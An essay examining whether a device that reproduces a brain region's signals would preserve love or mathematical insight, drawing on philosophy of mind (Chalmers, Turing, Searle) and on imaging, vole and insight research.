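# Could an artificial device that copies brain signals feel love or mathematical insight?

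## The argument and its four premises

Neuron replacement is a philosophical thought experiment about what would happen to a person's mind if an artificial part replaced some of their living brain tissue and sent the rest of the brain the signals that the tissue would have sent. Philosophers have mostly imagined replacing single neurons, one after another, but one can also imagine replacing a whole piece of the brain, in particular the piece on which some experience depends.

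Suppose a woman's love for her husband depends on certain circuits in her brain, and a surgeon replaces those circuits with a device. The device receives every signal the circuits used to receive, computes what they would have sent back, and sends it. Her heart still quickens when he comes through the door, because the nerves that speed it up get the same signals as before. She still worries when he is late, and if a friend asks whether she loves him, she says yes.

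Another example is a mathematician who has just seen why the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*². The sum can be drawn as a square of dots, with each odd number forming the L-shaped border that turns one square into the next larger one. If a device that sends the same signals replaces the circuits behind that moment of insight, he will still draw the picture, explain it to a student and try the same method on his next problem.

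Some people think the woman still feels love and the mathematician still has the moment of insight. They reason roughly that the original circuits affected the rest of the person only through their signals, and the device sends the same signals, so the feeling is the same too. The last step is a much larger inference than it looks, and it helps to define some terms before examining it.

### Experience, function and substrate

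*Experience*, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness, is what a state is like for the one who has it. *Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as the warmth of affection or the feeling of suddenly seeing why a proof works. A thermostat responds to the temperature of a room, but presumably it has no experience of cold.

The *function* of a state is its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. The philosopher David Chalmers precisely defines *functional organisation*, the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). To specify it, one lists a number of components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state and the system's outputs depend on earlier states and inputs. One does not mention what kind of thing the components are. Two systems are *functional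 isomorphs* if they share this organisation at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states. Chalmers requires corresponding states because his sleeping twin might otherwise count as sharing his organisation, even though the twin does not share his experiences.

The argument depends heavily on how detailed the copy is. NPR's *The Worst Way To Stay Alive Forever*, an essay against moving one's mind into a machine, borrows from the science writer Jim Holt a flow chart for pain with three boxes: tissue damage, then withdrawal, then "Ouch!" The chart leaves out nearly everything that goes on in a person who is hurt, and hardly anyone would think that a machine running it was in pain. Chalmers asks for a description detailed enough to determine everything the system does and would be disposed to do, and he thinks that in the brain the level of neurons is probably sufficient. Doubts about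 the flow chart don't automatically apply to a copy at that level.

The *substrate* is the material that implements the organisation. Ours is living cells, and another might be silicon. *Substrate independence* is the thesis that experience requires only the right organisation, not any particular material.

### How neurons signal

A neuron keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other cells raise or lower the voltage, and when it rises past a threshold the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels along the cell's output fibre. At the end of the fibre, the spike triggers the release of a chemical, called a transmitter, into the narrow gap before the next cell. The transmitter binds to receptors on that cell. Some receptors open channels for charged atoms, which shifts the cell's voltage within milliseconds. Others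 start chemical reactions inside the cell that change how readily it responds, for seconds, minutes or longer. Dopamine and oxytocin act mostly in this slower way, and they can spread beyond a single gap to reach many cells.

So the device would have to not only send electrical pulses but also release chemicals in the right amounts and detect the ones that arrive. Chalmers imagines a chip with tiny transducers that convert incoming electrical signals and chemical ions into digital form. The chip computes, and other parts convert the result back into electrical and chemical signals.

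### Four premises, two conclusions

Call the part of the brain to be replaced the *region*. It may be one area or a set of connected circuits. Its *boundary signals* are everything that passes between it and the rest of the brain and body and makes a difference to either. A *replacement device* takes in the region's incoming boundary signals and delivers the outgoing ones that the region would have produced. The argument then rests on four premises:

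1. *Location premise*: there is a region on which the experience of love, or of mathematical insight, depends.
2. *Boundary premise*: that region affects everything else only through electrical signals and chemical concentrations.
3. *Computation premise*: a device can compute and deliver the same outgoing signals in time.
4. *Experience premise*: if the signalling is preserved, the experience is preserved.

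People draw two conclusions from these premises, and it is easy to move from one to the other without noticing. The first, about behaviour, is that the person will go on acting and speaking as she would have anyway. The second, about experience, is that she will go on feeling what she would have felt.

The conclusion about behaviour follows from the boundary and computation premises alone. At the moment of the swap, the rest of her brain and body are just as they would have been. The device must start in a state that matches the region's, because the region's response to her husband's face depends on years of history with him. The device receives the same signals as the region would have, so it sends out the same signals. By the boundary premise, the region affected the rest of her only through those signals, so the rest of her enters the same next state as it would have. The rest of her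 then sends the device the same signals at the next moment, and the same reasoning applies to every later moment. The muscles she speaks and moves with lie outside the region, so everything she does stays the same, including what she says about her feelings.

One can put the boundary premise in symbols. Let *R* be the state of the rest of the brain and body, *O* the region's outgoing electrical and chemical signals, and *W* whatever arrives from the world outside. The premise is that

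*R*(next) = *F*(*R*, *O*, *W*),

where the region's inner state appears nowhere except through *O*. If the region had some further influence on its surroundings, *F* would contain another term, and a device that delivered only *O* would change the person's behaviour sooner or later. The defender's natural response would be to add the missing influence to the list and build a better device. That is a fair response as long as a device can produce the thing added.

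None of this reasoning is about feeling. Someone could accept the boundary and computation premises in full and still hold that the woman now declares her love without feeling any. Her testimony will not settle the question, because the conclusion about behaviour guarantees that she will say the same words whether or not she feels love. Inferring that her experience is the same because her behaviour is the same requires the experience premise. Neuroscience and engineering can tell us a good deal about the other three premises, which concern where love depends on the brain, what crosses a region's edge and what a device can compute. It is much less clear what measurement would bear on the experience premise.

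The word "signalling" in that premise could also mean either the signals at the region's edge alone or the causal steps inside it as well. A replacement device only has to get the signals right at the edge, so its insides might work quite unlike a network of neurons. An *emulation* is a working copy that reproduces the region's internal causal steps as well as its outputs. A person might well accept the experience premise for an emulation but reject it for a device that matches only at the edge.

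The location premise makes the argument about love, or about insight. Without it, the reasoning still applies to any region of the brain, but it may no longer have anything to do with love. If the surgeon replaced only the circuits that steady the eyes when the head turns, the woman's love would very likely survive, and we would learn little from that. The premise doesn't require the region to be small. If love draws on half the brain, the device has to replace half the brain. At the limit, the region is the whole brain, and the question becomes whether an entirely artificial brain could love.

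The premise also doesn't require the region to produce the feeling by itself. A feeling might depend on a region as a chord depends on one of its notes, with the rest of the brain supplying the others. In that case, the better question would be whether the woman feels love, now that part of what she feels with is artificial. Asking whether *the device* feels love would be misleading.

Separating the premises also shows that objectors may have little in common. Someone who believes that mathematical insight goes beyond anything a computer can do denies the computation premise, and would expect the mathematician's behaviour to change after the swap. Someone who believes that feeling needs living tissue denies the experience premise, and may expect no change in behaviour.

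### From Jefferson to the replaced neuron

The dispute over signals and feelings predates the thought experiment. In June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, gave a lecture called *The Mind of Mechanical Man*, in which he resisted comparing brains to the new electronic computers. He would not agree that machine equals brain until a machine could produce a concerto or a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". He said no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes, feel grief when its valves fused, or be charmed by sex. It could at most "artificially signal" such feelings, which he considered "an easy contrivance".

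Jefferson also complained that nervous mechanics alone cannot explain animals or people, because hormones complicate their behaviour so much. A defender of the replacement argument can accept this by counting hormones among the chemical concentrations. Jefferson's remark about artificial signalling is harder to accommodate, because the surgeon has installed a machine that signals love.

The mathematician Alan Turing quoted and answered Jefferson's demand in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper proposes an imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Turing argued that Jefferson's objection, taken to its extreme, means that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine. By the same standard, the only way to know that another man thinks is to be that man, but instead of arguing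 about this for ever we keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing then imagined questioning a machine about a sonnet it had written. Asked whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. Asked about "a winter's day", which does scan, it replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call the machine an easy contrivance if it could keep answering like this.

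The same paper lists falling in love among the things that people say no machine will ever do, along with being kind, having a sense of humour, and enjoying strawberries and cream. Turing doesn't answer the claim about love separately. He suggests that people have seen thousands of machines, each built for a narrow purpose, and have wrongly concluded that every machine must be like that. He also suspects that many of these complaints are Jefferson's objection in disguise. If someone describes how a machine could do one of these things, he says, the critic will find the method "really rather base".

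These replies work well against a critic who doubts what machines can do, but they leave Jefferson's point about feeling largely unanswered. Turing more or less says so. He grants that there is a mystery about consciousness, mentions "something of a paradox" in any attempt to localise it, and denies that one must solve such mysteries before answering his own question, which concerns performance. The polite convention does not help much with the woman in the example either. We extend it to strangers because we have no reason to think that they differ from us in the relevant way, but we know that a surgeon has changed something in her case, and the dispute is about whether that change is relevant.

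Another of Turing's replies bears on the computation premise. He was answering the objection that a digital machine could never mimic the nervous system, because the nervous system is continuous and a small error in the size of one impulse may make a large difference to the next. Turing replied that a digital machine need not reproduce the exact output of a continuous one, so long as it gives the right sort of answer with the right probabilities. Asked for the value of π, it could choose at random among figures from 3.12 to 3.16, with 3.14 the most likely. On this reading, a replacement device need only send signals that the region might equally well have sent. The woman then behaves as she might have behaved, which is slightly weaker than behaving exactly as she would have. Turing required only that an interrogator be unable to tell the difference, but neighbouring neurons may respond to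 differences that an interrogator would miss.

The idea of replacing neurons with chips came up in 1980, in the debate over the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. In Searle's own summary of the thought experiment, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book. By following the rules, he passes out correct answers to questions in Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. In a commentary on Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing a person's brain cells with circuit chips, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. If Searle were right that meaning depends on the brain's specific material, Pylyshyn argued, the person would keep talking exactly as before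 but would eventually "stop meaning anything by it". Other people would take the sounds for words, but to the speaker they would be just noises that the circuits caused.

Pylyshyn offered this as an absurd consequence of a view he rejected. He challenged Searle to say at which level the right stuff is supposed to matter, whether cells, proteins or atoms, since one could simulate any of them in the wrong stuff. But he may have overstated Searle's position. He took it to imply that a system was extremely unlikely to mean anything unless it was made of protoplasm or something essentially identical. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, allowed that silicon chips might be able to think, and said only that we don't yet know.

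The passage is also about meaning, whereas love and insight are cases of feeling. Meaning and feeling may be connected. Another commentator in the same issue, the philosopher Grover Maxwell, claimed that a machine with genuine thoughts would also have richly felt sensations and emotions. But Pylyshyn's example does not establish this further claim.

No single author seems to have been the first to put the argument in terms of love or mathematical insight. It is best understood as neuron replacement on the scale of a region. Chalmers uses gradual replacement to argue that experience would survive the change of material, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has since taken up the neuron-by-neuron story as well. Chalmers also explains how replacing single neurons leads to replacing a region. Once two neighbouring neurons have become chips, he notes, an ordinary digital connection can replace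 the transducers between them. As the replaced group grows, the biochemistry remains only at its edge. A region replaced in this way would be an emulation, with a chip for every cell and the old pattern of cause and effect still running inside it. The surgeon's device need not be an emulation, because it only has to reproduce the right signals at the region's edge.

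## Love: what would have to be reproduced, and where it lies in the brain

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky (2007), in *Falling in Love*, calls love a "suitcase-like word" that covers a parent's love for a child, a patriot's allegiance to a country and even a mathematician's devotion to proofs. Four kinds of love matter in the case of the woman whose surgeon has replaced some of her circuits, and they depend on her brain in different ways.

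### Feeling, drive, care and relationship

Love can be a *feeling* that comes and goes. The woman looks up, sees her husband loading the washing machine, and feels a wave of warmth that lasts seconds or minutes. This feeling is an experience in the sense defined earlier.

Love can also be a *drive*. She wants to be near him, thinks about him when she should be working, and will cross a city to spend an hour with him. Some psychologists regard romantic love as a specific emotion, but others think it is a goal-directed state that gives rise to many emotions, such as elation when he arrives and anxiety when he doesn't. *Reward, Motivation, and Emotion Systems Associated With Early-Stage Intense Romantic Love* (Aron, Fisher and colleagues, 2005) gives some reasons for the second view: romantic love is hard to control, has no facial expression of its own, and is focused on one reward. A second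 paper on the same volunteers, *Romantic love*, concludes that it is primarily a motivation system rather than an emotion.

A third kind is *care*. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *The Reasons of Love* (2004) that love is mainly a matter of the will. The lover wants the beloved to flourish for the beloved's own sake, and can't simply decide to stop. Warm feelings usually accompany this concern, but Frankfurt doesn't think love consists of them. The woman cares about her husband this way even when she is asleep or furious with him.

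Finally, love can be part of a *relationship* with a particular person. In *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argued that loving someone partly means valuing one's relationship with them and seeing it as a reason to act and feel in certain ways. On this view, the ten years the woman has spent with her husband help explain why she would not swap him for a stranger who was just as funny and slightly better looking.

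Minsky's own theory does not follow these distinctions. He thinks of a mind as a large collection of "resources", each with a specialised job, and of an emotional state as the result of some resources turning on and others turning off. When his character Charles becomes infatuated, some process turns off the resources he normally uses to notice another person's faults, and replaces some of his goals with ones he thinks his sweetheart wants him to have. Charles can still see, hear and speak, and he keeps most of his common-sense knowledge. If this is right, no single part of the brain contains Charles's love, and the device would have to reproduce the pattern in which many parts turn on and off.

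An imaginary student in Minsky's text complains that this account is too cold and doesn't explain the pleasures and pains of success and failure. I think the student has a point about the feeling of love. Describing which mental resources are turned on can explain why Charles overlooks his sweetheart's faults, but so far it doesn't explain why being in love feels like anything.

A replacement device would preserve the four kinds of love to different degrees. If a drive is just whatever steers a person's attention and effort towards someone, the woman keeps her drive, because the device steers the rest of her as the old circuits did. Most of her care survives for the same reason, since she will still put her husband's interests ahead of her own. But caring about someone may also include being disposed to grieve when he suffers. The device guarantees that she will weep and rush to the hospital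 if he is hurt, but only the experience premise could guarantee that she will feel grief. Their relationship consists largely of their past, which the operation can't undo, although the device must carry over whatever traces of those years the old circuits held. Whether she still feels love for him depends entirely on the experience premise.

One might reply that love without the feeling isn't love. In *Love in the Time of AI*, the philosopher Amy Kind points out that if love is an emotion, then there is something it is like to feel it, and only a conscious being can love. The writer David Levy suggests that we should take a robot's "I love you" at face value as long as the rest of its behaviour backs it up. Kind agrees that it would be a kind of bias to deny that a machine can love merely because it is a machine, but she thinks there is more to love than behaviour, since a good actor can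 behave lovingly without being in love.

The actor is a less convincing counterexample in the woman's case because she has no other wants to take over, as an actor's do when the play ends. If her husband dies, she will behave like a widow for the rest of her life. So the example shows that love requires the right state of mind as well as the right performance, but it doesn't show whether someone could have that state of mind without feeling anything.

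### Scans of people in love

Most of the human evidence on the location premise comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Blood flow rises where neurons are more active, so the scanner gives a blurred and slightly delayed picture of where activity has increased.

Bartels and Zeki (2000), in *The Neural Basis of Romantic Love*, scanned 17 people who professed to be "truly, deeply and madly in love". Each volunteer looked at photographs of their partner and of three friends of the same sex as the partner, whom they had known for at least as long. On a nine-point scale, the volunteers rated their feelings of love at about 7.5 for the partner and 3.2 for the friends. Four areas on both sides of the brain responded more to the partner:

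- the middle of the insula, a fold of cortex hidden in the side of the brain
- part of the anterior cingulate, on the brain's inner surface towards the front
- the caudate nucleus and the putamen, two deep structures that belong to the striatum and contribute to both movement and reward.

Several other areas, including the posterior cingulate, the amygdala and parts of the right prefrontal cortex, responded less to the partner than to the friends. Bartels and Zeki were surprised that such an overwhelming sentiment was accompanied by activity in so few areas, and concluded that a "functionally specialised system of the brain" underlies it.

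Aron and colleagues scanned ten women and seven men who had been in love for between one and 17 months. The volunteers looked at a photograph of their beloved for 30 seconds while thinking of happy but non-sexual times together, and separately at a photograph of an acquaintance they had no strong feelings about. Between photographs they counted backwards in sevens from a number such as 8,421, because feelings of love tend to linger. The beloved's face produced more activity than the acquaintance's did in the right caudate nucleus and in the right ventral tegmental area, a small group of cells in the midbrain that supplies dopamine to other areas. Volunteers who scored higher on a questionnaire about passion also showed more activity in part of the caudate.

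This activity can apparently last for decades. *Neural correlates of long-term intense romantic love* (2011) reports similar scans of 17 people married for an average of 21.4 years. The ventral tegmental area and the striatum again responded more to the partner, and so did several areas that earlier work had linked to a mother's attachment to her child.

In *Six types of loves differentially recruit reward and social cognition brain areas*, Rinne, Lahnakoski and colleagues (2024) used stories instead of faces and studied other kinds of love as well as romance. Their 55 volunteers were Finnish parents in loving relationships. In the scanner they heard 42 very short stories, which were either neutral or about love for a partner, a child, a friend, a stranger, a pet or nature. In one story the listener is in the laundry room with their partner and suddenly remembers what a lovely person the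 partner is. In a neutral story the listener is going home on the bus and the view is quite ordinary. After each story the volunteers spent ten seconds immersing themselves in the feeling.

Compared with the neutral stories, the stories about love for partners, children and friends produced widespread activity in reward areas, including the striatum and parts of the brainstem. Stories about love for strangers produced much less activity there. Love for people also engaged areas that help us think about other minds more than love for pets or nature did. When the story was about a pet, those areas responded more in pet owners than in other people. Everyone heard the same stories, so the difference presumably came from the listeners' own past with animals.

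### What the scans leave open

It is tempting to read these results as a map of where love happens, but each picture shows a difference between two conditions. If *A* is the activity at some point in the brain, Bartels and Zeki's map shows

*A*(partner) − *A*(friends).

Brain circuits that are equally active in both conditions, such as those that keep a person awake, don't appear on the map, even if nobody could love without them. A surgeon who replaced only the areas that do appear might miss much of what the feeling depends on.

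The map also depends on what love is compared with. The posterior cingulate and the amygdala were less active when people looked at a partner than when they looked at friends, but more active when people heard about a partner than when they heard about a bus ride. In the results of Rinne and colleagues, the anterior cingulate counts as more active for love because its activity fell less below the resting level during the stories about love than during the neutral ones. Because the neutral stories contained no social interaction, some of the difference in the areas for thinking about other minds may come simply from thinking about another person.

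The activity is also not unique to love. Aron and colleagues chose which reward areas to examine partly on the basis of earlier experiments with cocaine, money and chocolate. Bartels and Zeki note that all four of their areas seem to overlap with areas that become more active in drug-induced euphoria. *Neural mechanisms of brand love relationship dynamics* describes regions that love for commercial brands shares with romantic love, although signs of concern for others appeared only in romantic love. So a scientist who saw the ventral tegmental area become more active could not infer that the person was in love, because the person might have been thinking about chocolate.

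It is also hard to tell from a scan whether an area helps produce the feeling or merely responds to it. Seeing a beloved face makes people want to smile and move closer, and some of the extra activity might be preparation for those movements. Bartels and Zeki thought this explanation unlikely for the caudate and putamen, because studies of imagined and actual movement don't typically show activity in either structure. None of these experiments tested what happens when an area stops working, which is the direct way to find out whether love depends on it.

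Scans are even less informative about care. They record changes over seconds, but the woman cares about her husband for years, including hours when she isn't thinking of him. Her care presumably lies mostly in the strengths of connections between neurons, which fMRI doesn't measure.

The wider evidence on emotion also counts against a dedicated centre for love. In *The brain basis of emotion* (2012), the psychologist Kristen Lindquist and colleagues pooled imaging studies of anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness, and found little evidence that any of them had its own brain area. The amygdala, often thought of as the fear centre, was active in other emotions too. They concluded that emotions arise from general-purpose networks that also contribute to functions such as memory and attention. They did not include love, but it would be surprising if something so complicated had its own area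 when fear does not. Bartels and Zeki's claim of a specialised system is also weaker than it sounds, because they meant that the combination of areas was unique, and they expected those areas to recruit others.

The location premise doesn't require a love centre, since the region may have many other functions. The evidence makes it likely that this region is large, spread out, and shared with fear, appetite and the ability to understand other people. So the surgeon probably can't replace the woman's love alone. The same device would also have to handle her enjoyment of chocolate and her fear of heights. This doesn't refute the argument, but it makes the engineering much harder and means that she could lose more than her love if the experience premise were false.

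### Voles without the love hormone

If love has no brain area of its own, it may still depend on a particular chemical. The usual candidate is oxytocin, largely because of studies of the prairie vole, a small rodent that forms lasting pairs. A bonded vole huddles with its partner and often attacks strangers of the opposite sex. According to *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a review of this research, infusing oxytocin into a female's brain makes her prefer a partner to a stranger, and a drug that blocks oxytocin prevents the preference from forming.

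In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (2023), Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They used gene editing to breed three lines of voles, each with a different mutation that disabled the oxytocin receptor, and checked that a molecule that normally binds to the receptor no longer did so anywhere in the brain. They housed each mutant with a normal vole of the opposite sex for a week, then let the mutant choose between its partner and a stranger. Males and females from all three lines preferred to huddle with their partners. The mutants also cared for their young, although the pups of mutant mothers weighed less at weaning.

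A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026), found that females without the receptor preferred their partners after only six hours together, as normal females do. After five days, all ten normal males preferred their partners, but only five of the nine mutant males did, and three strongly preferred the stranger. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the receptor makes bonding more reliable in males without being strictly necessary for it.

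The replacement device may still need to handle oxytocin correctly. The mutant voles never had the receptor, so other chemical pathways may have taken over its job as the voles developed. Berendzen and colleagues saw no sign of this in the pathways they checked, but they couldn't rule it out. They also suggest that the drugs in earlier experiments may have affected other receptors. If other pathways did compensate in the mutants, a device that mishandled oxytocin might well disturb the attachment of the woman in the surgeon's case to her husband. Her brain developed with oxytocin, so a sudden change in adulthood would be more like giving a drug to an adult vole than like breeding a mutant.

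The experiments count against equating love with oxytocin. A machine that only released the hormone at the right moments would not reproduce even the drive towards one particular partner that has been demonstrated in voles. Nobody has found a way to tell from a vole's huddling whether it feels affection.

### Does love need a heart?

People in love talk about pounding hearts and weak knees, but the account so far treats love as something that happens in the brain. In *What Is an Emotion?* (1884), the psychologist William James argued that these bodily changes come first and that the emotion is our feeling of them. If we imagine a strong emotion and subtract every bodily sensation from it, he thought, only a cold intellectual judgement remains. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio developed a related view in *Descartes' Error* (1994), arguing that feelings depend on the brain's continuous picture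 of the state of the body.

Neither theory is an immediate problem for the woman, because she still has her body. The device sends the signals that quicken her heart, and signals about the faster heartbeat return to her brain. On James's theory, it matters where they arrive. If the tissue that registers her heartbeat lies outside the region, living cells still do that part of the feeling, and someone who doubts that devices can feel might grant that she has at least the bodily side of love. If that tissue lies inside the region, the device has taken over what James thought an emotion consists in, and whether she feels love depends entirely on the experience premise.

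The theories seem to pose a bigger problem for an artificial brain that has no body. Minsky replies that a brain never detects a tense muscle directly, but reacts only to signals from the nerves connected to it. Hormones in the blood are also signals about the body, so engineers could in principle supply both kinds to a brain that had no heart or muscles. On James's view, such a brain would be mistaken about its heart but could presumably still have the feeling, much as an amputee can feel pain in a missing hand. Damasio's theory also allows for this, since he proposed an "as if" loop in which the brain sometimes represents a bodily change that hasn't taken place.

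So a bodily theory of emotion adds to what the device or its engineers must supply. It rules out artificial love only if the feeling requires a living body rather than just the signals a body sends.

### A duplicate with no past

Love as a relationship raises a different problem, which we can isolate by leaving devices out. Suppose someone assembles an exact duplicate of the woman this morning from ordinary living cells, so that silicon is not an issue. Her brain is in the same state as the original's, and she seems to remember a wedding in the rain and ten years of breakfasts. When the husband walks in, her heart quickens and she smiles at him. Does she love him, or does she only feel as if she does?

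The duplicate almost certainly has the feeling. If a person's feelings at a given moment depend on the state of her brain and body at that moment, the duplicate feels the same warmth as the original. Her warmth would be real even though she is newly made, just as a headache in a newly made head would still hurt. She also has the drive, because she wants to be near him and would be miserable if he left.

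Care is a little harder to establish. She wants things to go well for someone, for his own sake, as Frankfurt requires. But her concern may not be for *him*, since she had never had any contact with him until he walked in. The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a similar doubt in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). He imagined a replica of himself that formed by accident in a swamp, and argued that it couldn't recognise his friends because it had never met them. If Davidson is right, the duplicate's thoughts weren't about the husband when she woke up. But this difficulty seems short-lived, because within a few minutes she has seen him and talked to him, and can want things for the man in front of her.

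She lacks the relationship, because she believes that she married him but she didn't. On Kolodny's account, she treats a shared history as her reason for loving him, but that history belongs to somebody else. We could say that she loves him by mistake, or that she has the state of mind of a loving wife without being one. I don't think it matters much which description we choose, as long as we don't infer from the missing history that her feelings are missing too.

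In the television drama that Kind discusses, a widow named Martha makes a similar complaint to a robot copy of her dead partner: "There's no history to you." In that case, the replica is the one who might be loved. Kind distinguishes the ways it fails to be the dead man from the ways it fails to be a person, and we should make the same distinction here. The duplicate isn't the woman the husband married, but nothing in the story suggests that she is less than a person. If the two stayed together for another ten years, they would have a history of their own.

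The woman with the device is in a much better position than the duplicate because she did marry her husband, most of her brain is the one she had when she married him, and the device only carries on the work of a part. The difference becomes less clear as the replaced part gets larger. If a surgeon replaced her whole brain in one operation, it would be hard to say whether the person who woke up was the woman her husband had married or a duplicate with her memories.

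## Mathematical insight and the claim that it cannot be computed

A mathematical insight can be right or wrong, so a device that takes over a mathematician's circuits has to keep him right about as often as before. Some people doubt that any computer could do this, because they think mathematicians can see truths that no computation could reach. If they are correct, the computation premise fails for insight, even if it holds for love. But people use "insight" to mean several things, and the doubt applies to only some of them.

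### Finding, understanding and suddenly seeing

One can find a correct result without understanding it. Someone who adds up odd numbers gets 1, then 4, 9 and 16, and may guess that the first *n* of them always add up to *n*². He can then prove it. If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², the next one is 2*n* + 1, and

*n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)².

A student can check this proof, agree with every step and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares.

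Understanding why the result holds is a further achievement, and it affects what a person can do next. If someone asks the mathematician for the sum of the odd numbers from 7 to 19, he sees them as the L-shaped borders that enlarge a square of side 3 to a square of side 10, and answers 100 − 9 = 91.

Insight can also include a momentary feeling of suddenly seeing the picture, though some people come to understand it slowly and never have that feeling. As with the woman's love, the right signals preserve what he does, such as finding results and applying them to new cases, but may not preserve the feeling.

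The French mathematician Henri Poincaré gave a famous account of his own discoveries in a 1908 lecture, *L’Invention Mathématique*. A sine wave repeats when shifted by a fixed distance, and Poincaré was studying functions that repeat under a richer family of transformations. For two weeks he tried to prove that no such functions existed. Then one evening he drank black coffee, couldn't sleep, and felt ideas colliding until pairs locked together. By morning he had established that a class of these functions existed, and he needed only a few hours to write out the results.

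Soon afterwards he went on a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus, it came to him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt perfectly certain, though he didn't check the idea then. He carried on with a conversation and verified the result when he got home.

As he stepped onto the omnibus, Poincaré had a feeling of certainty and a result that turned out to be correct, but no proof yet. He presumably had some understanding too, since the link to geometry helps to explain why the functions behave as they do. He admitted that the feeling sometimes deceived him, though it was just as vivid, and that he found this out only when he tried to write the proof. He noticed this especially with ideas that came to him in bed when he was half asleep.

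Poincaré thought that unconscious work produces many combinations of ideas, and that the few that reach consciousness are the ones that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty. If he was right, this sense helps mathematicians make discoveries. A device that replaced the circuits behind it would have to favour elegant combinations as the old circuits did, or the mathematician would produce different mathematics. The selection doesn't have to feel like anything, though, since on Poincaré's account most of it happens before the idea becomes conscious.

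### Whether understanding has a feel of its own

When the mathematician sees why odd numbers make squares, he pictures the dots differently, feels pleased, and perhaps mutters "of course". Philosophers disagree about whether he also has a distinct experience of understanding. Galen Strawson argued in *Mental Reality* (1994) that such experiences exist. He compared a French speaker and someone who knows no French listening to the same French news broadcast. The same sounds reach both, but their experiences differ, and Strawson thought the difference is the experience of understanding.

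Sceptics such as the philosopher Jesse Prinz reply that ordinary sensations, images and emotions can account for the difference. The French speaker hears where one word stops and the next begins, and the words call up images and feelings. The reply also works fairly well for the dots, because someone who has noticed the L-shaped borders sees the square grouped in a new way. It is less obviously right for proofs that offer little to picture. Two people might recite the same algebra in the same inner voice while only one understands it. A sceptic could say that the one who understands expects the next line and feels more confident, but it is hard to tell by introspection whether that is the whole difference.

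Psychologists have tried to identify what makes up the feeling of insight. Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, showed 70 people 37 magic tricks and asked them to work out how each was done. The participants rated each solution for the strength of their "aha" experience and for suddenness, certainty, surprise, pleasure, relief and drive. Pleasure, suddenness and certainty were the main components of the aha experience, and none of them is unique to understanding. That fits the sceptic's view, although a questionnaire is unlikely to detect an experience that its questions don't cover.

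The disagreement affects what the device would have to preserve. If the sceptic is right, the experience of mathematical insight consists of pleasure, confidence and imagery, which also occur outside mathematics. If Strawson is right, the mathematician could keep all of these and still lose part of the experience when the device goes in.

### Insight in the brain and at the blackboard

The location premise requires a region on which insight depends. In *Neural Activity When People Solve Verbal Problems with Insight*, Jung-Beeman, Bowden and colleagues (2004) used short word puzzles to look for one. Each puzzle consisted of three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and volunteers had 30 seconds to find a fourth that goes with all of them (here "apple"). After each answer, volunteers reported whether it had come with a feeling of insight, and about 56% of solutions had. The researchers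 could therefore compare solutions with and without the feeling on the same type of puzzle.

Jung-Beeman and colleagues scanned 18 people with fMRI and analysed the data from 13. The clearest difference between solutions with and without insight was in the anterior superior temporal gyrus, a fold of cortex towards the front of the right temporal lobe, which was more active for solutions with insight in 12 of the 13 people. In a second experiment, they recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 19 other people. A burst of fast oscillations, at about 39 cycles per second, appeared over the same part of the brain roughly 0.3 seconds before volunteers pressed a button to report a solution with insight. About a second earlier, a slower rhythm had increased over the right rear of the brain, which they interpreted as the brain temporarily reducing visual input.

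The details have not replicated well. *Deconstructing Insight* used similar puzzles, asked people to rate suddenness on a four-point scale, and found the fast oscillations further back in the brain and no effect in the slower rhythm. Stimulation is a more direct test because it changes brain activity instead of just recording it, but the results are mixed. In *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe*, a weak current through the scalp did not significantly affect insight on verbal problems. *Illumination Onset*, a theoretical paper, cites other experiments in which stimulating the temporal lobes increased the number of insight solutions. The right temporal lobe therefore probably contributes to some insights about words, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that mathematical insight happens there.

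Professional mathematicians seem to use quite different brain areas when they think about mathematics. Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, scanned 15 mathematicians and 15 people of equal academic standing in other fields. The volunteers heard a statement, had four seconds to think, and then classified it as true, false or meaningless. Some statements came from higher mathematics ("A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant") and others from general knowledge, such as the fate of debtors in ancient Greece. The mathematicians were correct on 63% of the mathematical statements and 65% of the others. The non-mathematicians did about as well on general knowledge but scored only 37% on mathematics, where guessing would have given 33%.

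In the mathematicians, mathematical statements activated the intraparietal sulci (towards the top and back of the brain), parts of the lower temporal lobes and parts of the prefrontal cortex, all on both sides. Algebra, analysis, geometry and topology all activated this network, which hardly overlapped with the areas for language. Easy mathematics activated it more than hard general knowledge did, so difficulty doesn't explain the result. The network did overlap with the areas that become active when anyone does simple arithmetic or looks at numerals, so a device that replaced it would also have to handle everyday arithmetic.

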